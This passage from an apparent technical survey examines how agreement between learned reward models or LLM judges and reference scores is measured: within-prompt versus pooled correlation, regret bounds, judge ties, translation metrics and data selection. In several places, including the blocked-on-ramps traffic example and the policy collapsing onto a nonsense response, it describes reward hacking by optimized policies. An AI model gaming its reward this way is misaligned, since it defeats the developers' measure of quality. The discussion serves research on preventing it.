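| 1 | 7.4% | 5.06 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 |

The reference reward rises a little and then collapses. An auditor who checked 100 responses from the starting policy would have a 90% chance of seeing no nonsense, in which case they would measure a correlation of exactly 1. These policies are also optimal under a KL penalty, so such a penalty doesn't by itself prevent the collapse.

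Best-of-n selection takes longer to fail. With 16 draws, the nonsense response appears only 1.6% of the time and the mean reference reward is about 5.9. With 1,000 draws, it appears 63% of the time and the mean is about 2.2. A developer who saw a large improvement with best-of-16 would have learned very little about the effects of harder optimization. Shapira and colleagues note the same danger for sycophancy, where rare agreeable responses with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of change.

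Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, put a limit on the damage. Regret is how much reference reward is lost by optimizing the learned reward instead of the reference reward. (They subtract the KL penalty from both sides of the comparison.) If a developer collects labels on responses drawn from some distribution $\rho$, then

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\; C \;\operatorname{Var}_\rho(H - M).$$

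The last factor is the variance of the reward model's error on the labelled data. It is a variance rather than a mean squared error because a constant error doesn't change the optimized policy. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under an optimized policy to its probability under $\rho$. The optimized policies are those trained on $M$, on $H$, or on any mixture of the two rewards. In the example, with labels from the starting policy and $\lambda = 2$, $C$ is at least 840 because optimization raises the nonsense response's probability from 0.1% to 84%.

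Choosing $\rho$ well can therefore help more than collecting many labels from the starting policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a judge overrates $K$ bad outputs that together have probability $\varepsilon$. Finding and correcting these errors takes roughly $1/\varepsilon$ times as many labels from the starting policy as from a distribution designed to include whatever an optimized policy might produce. But the design assumes that the reference reward is reasonably close to the judge's, and they acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this.

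### Low error, high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove two general results that seem to conflict. A sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model has that error and still produces a policy with high regret, which they call an error-regret mismatch.

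The results are compatible because the threshold for "sufficiently low" error depends on the data. Suppose a bad response makes up one in 1,000 test examples and the reward model's average absolute error is 0.01 points. Even if all the error fell on that response, the reward model could overrate it by at most 10 points. Cutting the average error to 0.0001 would reduce this to 0.1 points, too little to do much harm. But if the error stays at 0.01 and the bad response makes up only one in a million examples, the reward model could overrate it by 10,000 points.

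Test error therefore doesn't give a useful limit on regret without information about coverage. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* traces the problem to data that miss important scenarios. A developer can't easily detect this gap from the test score, because the test omits the same scenarios.

Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist with policy regularization, which penalizes a policy for straying from its starting point. In the three-response example, for instance, a strong enough penalty would keep $\lambda$ near 0.5 and avoid the collapse, but how strong it must be depends on a response that the audit will probably miss.

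### What a correlation can guarantee

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the correlation between learned and reference reward under the starting policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing the learned reward in a way that leaves the policy with less reference reward than it started with. Their main theorem bounds this loss.

Write $\Delta H$ and $\Delta M$ for the changes in mean reference and learned reward between the starting policy $\pi_0$ and a new policy $\pi$. Let $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_M$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under $\pi_0$, and let $r > 0$ be their correlation. Then

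$$\frac{\Delta H}{\sigma_H} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta M}{\sigma_M} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}\right), \qquad \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right] - 1.$$

The $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence grows when the new policy makes rare responses common. The reference reward accounts for a share $r^2$ of the variance in the learned reward, and the remaining $1 - r^2$ is error. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the policy moves only towards responses where the error is large and positive. The square root is the most learned reward that a policy could gain from errors alone at that divergence.

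In the three-response example, the bound is nearly exact. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it guarantees a gain of at least 0.17 points of reference reward, and the actual gain is 0.20. At $\lambda = 1$ the guaranteed and actual gains are both 0.06. At $\lambda = 2$ the divergence has risen to about 705, the bound allows a loss of up to 4.22 points, and the actual loss is 4.07. An auditor can compute the bound without reference scores for the new policy's responses, using the correlation and standard deviations under the starting policy, the change in learned reward, and the divergence.

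But the bound requires the true correlation. An auditor whose 100 responses happened to include no nonsense would use $r = 1$. The square root would then be zero, and the bound would appear to guarantee large gains at any $\lambda$.

There is also a problem with prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues compute the correlation over all pairs of states and actions, so for a language model it is the pooled $r_{\text{all}}$, including the part between prompts. The policy can raise the learned reward only through differences within prompts. Applying the inequality from their proof to those differences gives

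$$\frac{\Delta M}{\sigma_M} \le \sqrt{(1-b_M)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}.$$

The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if $r_{\text{all}}^2$ is greater than $b_M$, the between-prompt share of the variance in the learned scores. Landesberg reported a share of 74% for a language-model judge, so the pooled correlation would have to exceed 0.86 in that case. In the four-response example, $r_{\text{all}}^2$ is 0.78 and $b_M$ is 0.94, so the correlation of 0.88 does not guarantee a gain at any $\lambda$.

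An auditor can fix this by subtracting each prompt's mean from both sets of scores before using the bound, which is valid because prompt offsets affect neither $\Delta H$ nor $\Delta M$. The correlation in the formula is then $r_{\text{within}}$. In the four-response example, this correlation is −1. The theorem requires a positive correlation, so the auditor would know not to optimize this reward.

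Even with the right correlation, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the right-hand side is positive. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which the right-hand side can never exceed zero, even though a policy that is better on both rewards exists. The theorem also doesn't apply to a policy that produces responses the starting policy never would. And a policy that beats the starting policy can still have high regret, since the starting policy may be far from optimal.

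The theorem suggests penalizing the $\chi^2$ divergence during training, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments. One was a traffic simulator that used average speed as a stand-in for short journeys. Without a penalty, the policy learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. In the language-model environment, where a larger reward model served as the reference, the starting policy scored 16.37 and the policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. Training with the $\chi^2$ penalty gave 16.94 and training with the usual KL penalty gave 16.81, so the choice of penalty mattered much less than having one. The penalized scores are for the best penalty strength tried, as measured by the reference reward, which a developer often couldn't check so thoroughly.

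In tasks with many steps, the result also depends on what the penalty compares. In a glucose simulator, the policy chose insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. Penalizing changes in the choice of dose in each state failed to improve on the starting policy, because the effects of slightly smaller doses added up over time and took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in how often the policy reached each state did improve on the starting policy. The two penalties are the same when a language model writes a single response and the episode ends.

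## How much agreement remains among responses to the same prompt?

Landesberg measured both parts of the agreement on one set of data. The main study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four candidate responses to each. OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as judge, with instructions to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and to give each response a whole-number score from 0 to 100. Landesberg then compared these scores with stored reference labels. Unlike a reward model, this judge had not been trained on comparisons, but it also turns each response into a number, so the same statistics apply.

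Across all the responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. With the between-prompt shares already mentioned (81% for the reference scores and 74% for the judge's), the decomposition formula gives the contribution of the within-prompt part:

$$0.27 \times \sqrt{(1-0.81)(1-0.74)} \approx 0.06.$$

This is approximate because the inputs are rounded, but it means that about 0.41 of the 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts had received better answers. The overall figure would have been 0.41 if the judge had shown no within-prompt agreement, and only 0.63 if that agreement had been perfect.

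### Two points out of nine

Recovery measures how much a judge helps with selection. It is the gain from selecting by the judge over random choice, as a share of the gain from perfect selection:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{V_{\text{judge}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{perfect}} - V_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $V$ is the mean reference score of the responses selected in that way. The GPT-5 judge's recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.8% to 23.2%). It picked the response with the highest reference score on 31.6% of prompts (its top-1 accuracy), compared with about 25% expected from random choice among four responses.

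Landesberg also reports the mean reference score when the reference replaces the judge in choosing responses for a random 10%, 25% or 50% of prompts. Extrapolating linearly to 0% and 100% gives about 78 points out of 100 for the judge's choices and 85 for perfect ones. Because the judge recovered 21% of the possible gain over random choice, random choice would score about 76. The judge therefore gained roughly two points out of a possible nine.

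In an idealized case, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose the reference scores $H$ of the responses to a prompt follow a standard normal distribution, and the judge's scores are $M = \rho H + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is independent standard normal noise. A response that the judge scores $M$ has an expected reference score of $\rho M$. Because $M$ and $H$ have the same distribution, the highest of $n$ judge scores is on average as high as the highest of $n$ reference scores. Selecting the response with the highest judge score therefore achieves, on average, a share $\rho$ of the possible gain. The GPT-5 judge's recovery would then be 27%. Its actual recovery is six points lower, which Landesberg attributes partly to tied scores.

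### Tied scores

The judge could give 101 different scores but used only about 20, and it gave both responses the same score in 67% of same-prompt pairs. Most of the variance in its scores lies between prompts, so the responses to any one prompt receive only a few of the 20 values. Twenty values would be enough if the responses to each prompt were spread across them. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, replacing continuous scores with 20 values reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

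When the judge gave two responses different scores, it agreed with the reference about their order 67.6% of the time. With ties broken at random, it would agree with the reference on about 56% of all pairs.

On a subset of 500 prompts, at least two responses tied for the top score 99% of the time. Averaging five independent scores for each response cut this to 29%. But breaking ties doesn't help much if the judge's scores are a poor guide to which response is better, and accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

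Rescaling the scores doesn't improve selection either. Landesberg tried isotonic calibration, which fits a curve that never decreases from the judge's scores to the reference scores. On average across five judges, this raised the overall correlation by about 23% but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. The curve corrects the scale of the scores but can't reverse the order of two responses.

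The ties also make it hard to tell when to consult the more expensive reference. The gap between the judge's top two scores is a poor guide because those scores were nearly always equal. Asking the judge for a confidence interval along with each score worked better. When the reference could be consulted on 25% of prompts, choosing those with the widest intervals captured 26% of the possible improvement over choosing prompts at random, while choosing by the gap between the top two scores captured 5%.

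### Comparing instead of scoring

Another way to avoid ties is to show the judge two responses and ask which is better. Landesberg's instructions allowed a tie only if the two were indistinguishable. In a matched test, comparing pairs this way raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, which suggests that the judge could tell many responses apart even when it scored them equally.

It is less clear that comparisons help with four candidates. An exploratory test on 3,741 prompts combined the available comparisons into a ranking, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. However, the logs contained all six possible pairs for only 0.02% of prompts, so nearly all of these rankings came from incomplete tournaments. When Landesberg ran complete tournaments, comparing did worse than scoring:

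| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, scoring each response | Recovery, comparing all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as much text. Landesberg concludes that forcing a choice helps only when the judge's comparisons are accurate enough. Forcing a choice can introduce bias, while breaking ties at random does no harm on average. Landesberg also cites other work in which comparisons amplified judges' biases.

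The main study's margin of error was about 2.2 percentage points with 5,000 prompts. If prompts vary as much in these smaller tests, the margin is about 16 points with 100 prompts and 25 with 40. The tournaments therefore show that the large gain on pairs did not reappear, but they don't establish that comparing is worse.

The 79.8% for GPT-5 is more surprising, since a judge of the same name had a recovery of 21.0% in the main study. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Some other difference between the two tests probably mattered much more than the choice between scoring and comparing. The 21.0% is therefore a poor guide to how well GPT-5 selects in general, although it still shows how little selection can gain when the overall correlation is 0.47.

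### Easy pairs

The four candidates in the main study were of similar quality. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the same prompts, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, agreement on the order of pairs rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%. The averages rose because the judge correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs with one unhelpful response. It was no better at telling the original candidates apart.

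Subtracting each prompt's mean doesn't stop deliberately bad answers from inflating agreement, because the difference between them and serious answers lies within the prompt. Bad answers can also inflate recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves. Suppose that random choice among four serious answers averages 76 points, the judge's choices average 78 and perfect choices average 85. Recovery is then 2/9, or 22%. Adding a fifth answer worth 16 points, which the judge always rejects, lowers the random average to 64 and leaves the other two averages unchanged, so recovery rises to 14/21, or 67%. A policy that never writes such bad answers doesn't benefit from the judge's ability to reject them.

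### Five judges

Landesberg compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Pairs tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

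The overall correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. Recovery is within six points of the within-prompt correlation in each row, roughly as the idealized calculation predicts. The overall correlation is 11 to 23 points higher than recovery.

Ties explain much of the difference between the top two judges. When Claude Sonnet 4 gave two responses different scores, it ordered them correctly 77.7% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.2 at 76.5%. But Sonnet gave far more pairs equal scores. If coin tosses decided the ties, Sonnet would order about 61% of all pairs correctly and GPT-5.2 about 70%.

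The five judges rank in the same order by overall correlation as by recovery. A developer who used the correlation only to choose among these judges would have chosen correctly, but would have expected too much from the one they chose.

The within-prompt correlation isn't a perfect guide to recovery either. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes useful at a correlation of roughly 0.4, and estimates that 0.17 is enough for a recovery of 25%. Yet the main study's judge had a correlation of 0.27 and a recovery of only 21.0%. In another test, with GPT-5.2 as the reference, GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of only 2%. With enough reference labels to compute a within-prompt correlation, it makes sense to compute recovery from them as well.

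The gap between the two correlations was smaller on 512 mathematics problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, so the overall figure was only slightly too high. The judge still recovered only about 30% of the possible gain.

### Several attempts by one model

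The candidates in the main study came from different systems. Landesberg also ran a pilot closer to normal use, with 24 prompts and four responses to each from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, well above the 0.47 in the main study, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29. The judge tied 69% of pairs, and recovery was 2.2%.

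With 24 prompts, the margin of error on that recovery is probably around 30 points, so the pilot can't show that selection from a single model is harder than selection across models. There is a good reason to expect it to be, though. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine models answered 497 prompts five times each. It splits the variance in the judged usefulness of the responses into four parts:

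| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| The prompt, for all models alike | 44% |
| The model, averaged over prompts | 7.4% |
| A model's particular strength or weakness on a prompt | 24% |
| Differences between repeated draws | 25% |

A developer who picks among different models can use all the variation except the 44% that lies between prompts. With only one model, the 24% that comes from a model's particular strength on a prompt raises or lowers all its attempts together, so it also becomes variation between prompts. The between-prompt share is then (44 + 24)/(44 + 24 + 25), or about 73%. The developer can select only on the remaining variation between draws, some of which may be noise in the judging.

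All of Landesberg's tests used a fixed judge to choose among finished responses, without training a policy. The slope calculation implies that weak within-prompt agreement slows the first improvements in training, but these tests provide no evidence about what happens after many updates.

### Who supplied the reference?

Landesberg acknowledges that the reference labels are only proxies for quality, and their source is unclear. One remark in the paper implies that people supplied them, but the data seem to come from an earlier benchmark, described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). That benchmark contains responses to about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from four ordinary configurations of Llama models and one deliberately unhelpful one. GPT-5 provided the reference scores, which vary randomly between runs, and scored each response only once.

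If the later study reused those scores, its main result compares GPT-5 with GPT-5, and the 0.47 is not direct evidence of agreement with people. Random variation in the reference scores would also lower the within-prompt correlation, because errors in individual scores are large compared with the differences between responses to one prompt. The high figures for GPT-5.2 might partly reflect its similarity to the model that produced the reference scores.

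Human labels wouldn't settle the matter, because the results can depend heavily on who provides them. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares a judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from a panel of three experts and from five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, depending on the quality being rated, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, at 0.61 to 0.63, but hardly at all with the experts. These correlations are calculated across all the summaries, so they don't show how either group would have ordered summaries of the same article.

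### Newer judges and trained reward models

More recent judges do very well on standard benchmarks. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matches the reference choice on 96.4% of pairs in JudgeBench and 95.6% in RewardBench, and Claude Opus 4.6 is within about a point on both. On MT-Bench, both models match about 85% of pairs when ties are left out. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.5 there. Prompt offsets can't inflate pairwise agreement, but easy pairs can, so these results can't be converted into a recovery among several attempts by one model.

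*Poolwise* is the closest follow-up with trained reward models, although it doesn't repeat Landesberg's recovery test. It includes the judges Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and averages ten scores from each judge for every response. Sonnet still tied 27% of same-prompt pairs and Haiku tied 36%, so a stronger judge and repeated scoring evidently don't eliminate ties.

*Poolwise* also measures how much of the variance in scores lies between prompts, using two public collections of responses with human helpfulness ratings. On HelpSteer, the share was 45% to 65% for 18 released scorers and 26% for the human ratings. On HelpSteer2, it was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings.

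Landesberg's data had large between-prompt shares on both sides. In HelpSteer2, the human ratings have almost no between-prompt variance for the reward models to agree with, so the between-prompt term in the formula nearly vanishes. The overall correlation is then roughly

$$r_{\text{all}} \approx r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{1-b_M}.$$

With $b_M$ between 0.34 and 0.64, a reward model with a within-prompt correlation of 0.6 would have an overall correlation of only 0.36 to 0.49. The overall correlation would understate how well that reward model selects among responses.

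## When is the pooled figure the right one to report?

An agreement figure is useful for a decision if it uses the same comparisons as the decision. For best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, the relevant figure is within-prompt agreement. But a developer choosing between two finished systems compares averages, and one picking the best part of a large dataset compares responses to different prompts. For those decisions, the within-prompt figure, rather than the pooled one, can be misleading.

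Machine translation researchers have argued about this for much longer than reward model researchers have. They use automatic metrics, programs that score translations in place of people. A metric does much the same job as a reward model, with the source sentence as the prompt and the translation as the response. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared these metrics with human ratings for well over a decade.

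### Ranking systems and ranking translations

Wei (2019) explains two standard ways to test a metric in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*. For a system-level correlation, researchers average each translation system's metric scores and human scores over a test set and correlate the averages, so each system is one point. For a segment-level correlation, each translated segment, usually a sentence, is one point. BLEU, an old metric based on the word sequences a translation shares with a human translation, had system-level correlations above 0.9 for translation into English but segment-level correlations below 0.5.

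Newer metrics, which are neural networks trained on human ratings, show a similar gap. XCOMET was the best metric at WMT in 2023. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) lists how XCOMET and people ranked 15 Chinese-to-English systems, and the correlation between the two rankings works out to 0.94. For translations of the same sentence, *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations of only 0.33 and 0.37 for two versions of XCOMET.

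Wei notes that researchers rely on system-level scores to choose between model designs or to show that a new system beats an old one, while a high segment-level correlation might make a metric usable as a training objective. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) also consider segment-level figures more relevant to improving a system's output.

"Segment-level" is still ambiguous, because researchers can group the translations in three ways before computing the correlation:

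| Grouping | What the correlation compares | A decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| None | All translations of all sentences by all systems | Keeping the best translations from a mixed collection |
| By source sentence | Different translations of one sentence, averaged over sentences | Choosing among candidate translations |
| By system | One system's translations of different sentences, averaged over systems | Sending a system's worst translations to a human editor |

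In the early years of WMT, annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, so only those could be compared. Later annotators scored each translation separately, which made any two translations comparable. The organizers used no grouping in 2021, arguing that either kind of grouping gives only a partial view. They used all three options in 2022 and no grouping again for the segment-level correlation in 2023.

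Agrawal and colleagues measured how much the choice matters, using English-to-German translations from 2023. Experts had marked the errors in each translation, taking off one point for a minor error and five for a major one. These are the rank correlations with the experts' scores:

| Metric | No grouping | By source sentence | By source sentence, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 0.705 | 0.461 | 0.250 |
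| MetricX-23 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.301 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |

XCOMET-XL is well ahead of COMET without grouping, but they order translations of the same sentence equally well. The last column covers only translations without major errors, which make up most of a strong system's output. Correlations there are lower still, partly because the experts' scores lie in a narrow range and often tie. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to find errors, does best on these translations, although it ranks third of the five without grouping.

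BLEU's correlation improves when translations are grouped by sentence. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this is because BLEU was designed to compare translations of the same source. Whether grouping raises or lowers the figure can also depend on the type of correlation. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead of rank correlation, COMET's figure on the same data rises from 0.42 without grouping to 0.51 with it.

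### Scoring a translation without reading it

Because some sentences are harder to translate than others, a metric can predict human scores without evaluating the translation. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) built "sentinel metrics" to test how well this works. One is a neural network trained on several years of human ratings, with only the source sentence as input. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it cannot help choose among them.

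They then added it to the 2023 ranking of metrics for Chinese-to-English translation. With no grouping it came fourth, ahead of COMET and GEMBA-MQM. Grouping by system put it third. When they grouped by source sentence, it fell to joint last, as it had to, and GEMBA-MQM rose from seventh to joint first. (These ranks count metrics as tied when the difference between them isn't statistically significant.)

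The best trained metrics may be using the same information as the source-only sentinel. XCOMET's scores correlated at 0.75 with the sentinel's but only 0.65 with human scores. Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that the two metrics have similar designs and training data, which would raise the correlation between them. They also found that XCOMET almost never gave a score above 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although experts rated many of these as perfect or nearly so. Long translations contain more errors on average, so a metric that marks them all down will agree better with human scores when all translations are pooled, but it will score the good ones too low.

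Perrella and colleagues call such patterns spurious correlations and recommend always grouping by source sentence. That is right for a metric used to choose among translations, but it goes too far as a general rule, because a sentence's difficulty helps predict how well it will be translated. An editor with time to check a tenth of a system's output would do well to start with the hard sentences, and the source-only sentinel could help find them. It could not detect a bad translation of an easy sentence, though, so the editor would also want to know how much a metric adds to the sentinel.

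### Pooling the differences

Grouping by source sentence makes each correlation noisy, because it is based on only a dozen or two translations. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) describes a sentence for which every translation is perfect except one with a trivial error. That translation is an extreme outlier, so the correlation depends on whether the metric scores it below the others. Because averaging gives every sentence the same weight, this one counts as much as a sentence where half the translations are seriously wrong.

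Ties can also inflate the average of per-sentence correlations. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, the correlation for that sentence is undefined, and in practice researchers leave it out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few coarse bins, which produced many such ties on the hard sentences. The average correlation rose by a large margin, although the rounded scores contained less information.

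DiIanni and Deutsch avoid both problems by pooling differences instead of scores. For every pair of translations of the same sentence, they take the difference between the two human scores and the difference between the two metric scores. They then compute a single correlation over the differences from all sentences, which uses the whole dataset without comparing translations of different sentences.

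The result turns out to be the within-prompt correlation under another name. For a prompt $g$ with $n$ responses,

$$\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j}(H_i-H_j)(M_i-M_j) = \operatorname{Cov}(H,M \mid g),$$

and the same identity with $M$ replaced by $H$ gives the variance. If every prompt has the same number of responses, the correlation of the pooled differences is therefore the average covariance within prompts divided by the square roots of the two average variances within prompts, which is $r_{\text{within}}$. Its numerator is also the initial slope of the reference reward under weak optimization. Prompts whose responses differ a lot count for more in both, so this measure suits ordinary reinforcement learning better than an average of separate correlations does.

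One extreme score can distort the whole pooled figure, a weakness the average doesn't share. DiIanni and Deutsch consider this acceptable because outliers are easier to find and remove than random noise.

They applied the measure to English-to-German results from WMT 2024, which also included sentinel metrics:

| Metric | Pooled scores | Average of separate correlations | Pooled differences |
|---|---|---|---|
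| XCOMET | 0.459 | 0.404 | 0.443 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | 0.393 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| COMET-22 | 0.311 | 0.381 | 0.322 |
| BLEU | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.151 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.306 | 0.298 | 0.223 |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The source-only sentinel still beats BLEU easily when scores are pooled, but for most real metrics the gap between pooled and within-sentence agreement has nearly disappeared. Of the 23 metrics that aren't sentinels, 14 have a higher correlation for pooled differences than for pooled scores. This may be because the 2024 data cover more translation systems, which would make the translations of each sentence more varied, or because difficulty matters less in this test set.

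A small gap doesn't mean that the metrics order same-sentence pairs well. The best metric got 54% of these pairs right, meaning that it either ordered them as the experts did or scored them as ties when the experts did. Scoring every pair as a tie would get 43% right.

### Comparing whole systems

Good agreement on individual translations doesn't guarantee a good ranking of systems either. XCOMET had a correlation of 0.65 with human scores over all the Chinese-to-English translations of 2023, which is very high for this task. Yet von Däniken and colleagues found that the same XCOMET score corresponded to different average human scores for different systems. At an XCOMET score of 0.7, the average human score was −5.2 for translations by Lan-BridgeMT, the system people rated highest, and −10.2 for those by NLLB-Greedy, the one they rated lowest.

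To measure this, they converted XCOMET's scores to the human scale with one curve fitted to all the systems together, then compared each system's converted average with its true average. XCOMET underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.8 points and overrated NLLB-Greedy by 2.0. Together, these errors remove more than half of the 4.5-point gap between the two systems' true averages. NLLB-Greedy moved up from 15th place to 12th. Averaging cancels most of the error on single translations, but it doesn't remove an error that favours one system on every sentence.

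Reward models have the same fault. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores that each of five reward models gave to a range of AI systems on 805 questions, and compared these averages with the systems' ratings on Chatbot Arena. The correlation was strongly positive for all five. But some systems scored much higher than their ratings justified, notably Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preference data. The other overrated systems had also been trained this way.

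Arena ratings are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a difference in rating implies a win rate. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO had a rating of 1216 and GPT-4o-mini had 1272, so people should prefer the Gemma model's answer about 42% of the time. Judging by the mismatch that Zhu and colleagues report, one popular reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, preferred the Gemma model's answer about 79% of the time. For the least biased of the five reward models, the figure was about 51%. A developer choosing between the two systems would have made the wrong choice with either reward model, despite the strong overall correlation.

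Their proposed correction uses only aggregate information. They add a single constant to all of the reward model's scores for the overrated system so that the system's average win rate matches the one implied by the Arena ratings. They then use the adjusted scores to relabel pairs of responses to 20,000 prompts and train the reward model further on the new labels. The Skywork model's accuracy on the chat questions of RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs, rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training on the unadjusted labels had almost no effect (68.9%).

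So ratings of whole systems can improve judgments of single pairs. The gains were smaller for reward models with less bias, and the least biased one did not improve overall. The constant also lowers the system's good answers as much as its bad ones. Before the adjustment, emojis appeared in preferred responses 2.4 times as often as in rejected ones. Afterwards the ratio was 0.6, which looks like a new bias against emojis.

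A developer who has some human ratings can correct for this kind of bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) estimates the difference between two systems from metric scores on a large set of inputs, and uses human ratings on a small subset to remove the metric's bias. For each pair of systems, the metric's usefulness then depends on how the difference in human score correlates with the difference in metric score across inputs, rather than on the system-level ranking or the ordering of responses to one prompt. If the unrated set is large, the square of this correlation is approximately the share of human ratings that the metric saves. A metric with a correlation of 0.63 would save about 40%. So would one with a correlation of −0.63, which would be terrible for choosing responses but makes errors predictable enough to correct.

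### Selecting data across prompts

*Poolwise* provides the strongest case for keeping prompt-level information. It tests how well reward models filter data. The main test uses 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, which humans rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A reward model scores all 1,512 responses and keeps the top 30%, or 454, regardless of which prompts they answer. Its result is the average human rating of the responses it keeps.

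Random selection would give an average of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33.

The experiment then removed the prompt-level part of the scores. Two small language models wrote twelve extra responses to each prompt, and the average score of these was subtracted from the scores of the prompt's four candidates. This leaves the order of each prompt's candidates unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the largest drop, losing about three-quarters of its advantage over random selection.

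The loss equals the share of the selection that changed multiplied by the difference in average rating between the new responses and the ones they replaced. For the same Skywork model, half of the selection changed, and the new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced, which gives $0.50 \times (2.65 - 3.31) = -0.33$. Subtracting the prompt average had shifted the selection from prompts with good answers to prompts with poor ones.

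*Poolwise* also calculates how much better each reward model could have done by taking more responses from some prompts and fewer from others, without changing the order within any prompt. This would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts as well would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06, so nearly all of the room for improvement on this task was in comparing prompts. The calculation is somewhat optimistic, though, because it uses the human ratings, including any noise in them, to decide how many responses to take from each prompt.

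The result also holds for other kinds of scorer and other datasets. The judges Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 0.10 and 0.22 points on the same task. For all six reward models, the share of selected responses that followed instructions a program can check, such as a required format, fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, five of the six did worse and one was essentially unchanged.

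The prompt-level part of the scores is useful even though three of the six reward models, including the two with the largest losses, were trained on comparisons within prompts, which leave that part undetermined. The information seems to come from scoring each response against its own prompt. When a fixed generic instruction replaced the prompt, the correlation between a prompt's average model score and its average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

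Training can also teach this information directly. If a reward model learns to predict ratings, its squared error on the responses to one prompt splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (M_i-H_i)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[(M_i-\bar M_g)-(H_i-\bar H_g)\big]^2 + (\bar M_g-\bar H_g)^2.$$

The first part covers differences within the prompt, and the second covers the prompt's average. *Poolwise* compares three versions of the same small reward model that differ only in the second part. One version learned the correct averages, one learned averages shuffled between prompts, and one was trained without the second part. All three used the same data, and each was trained five times from different random starting points.

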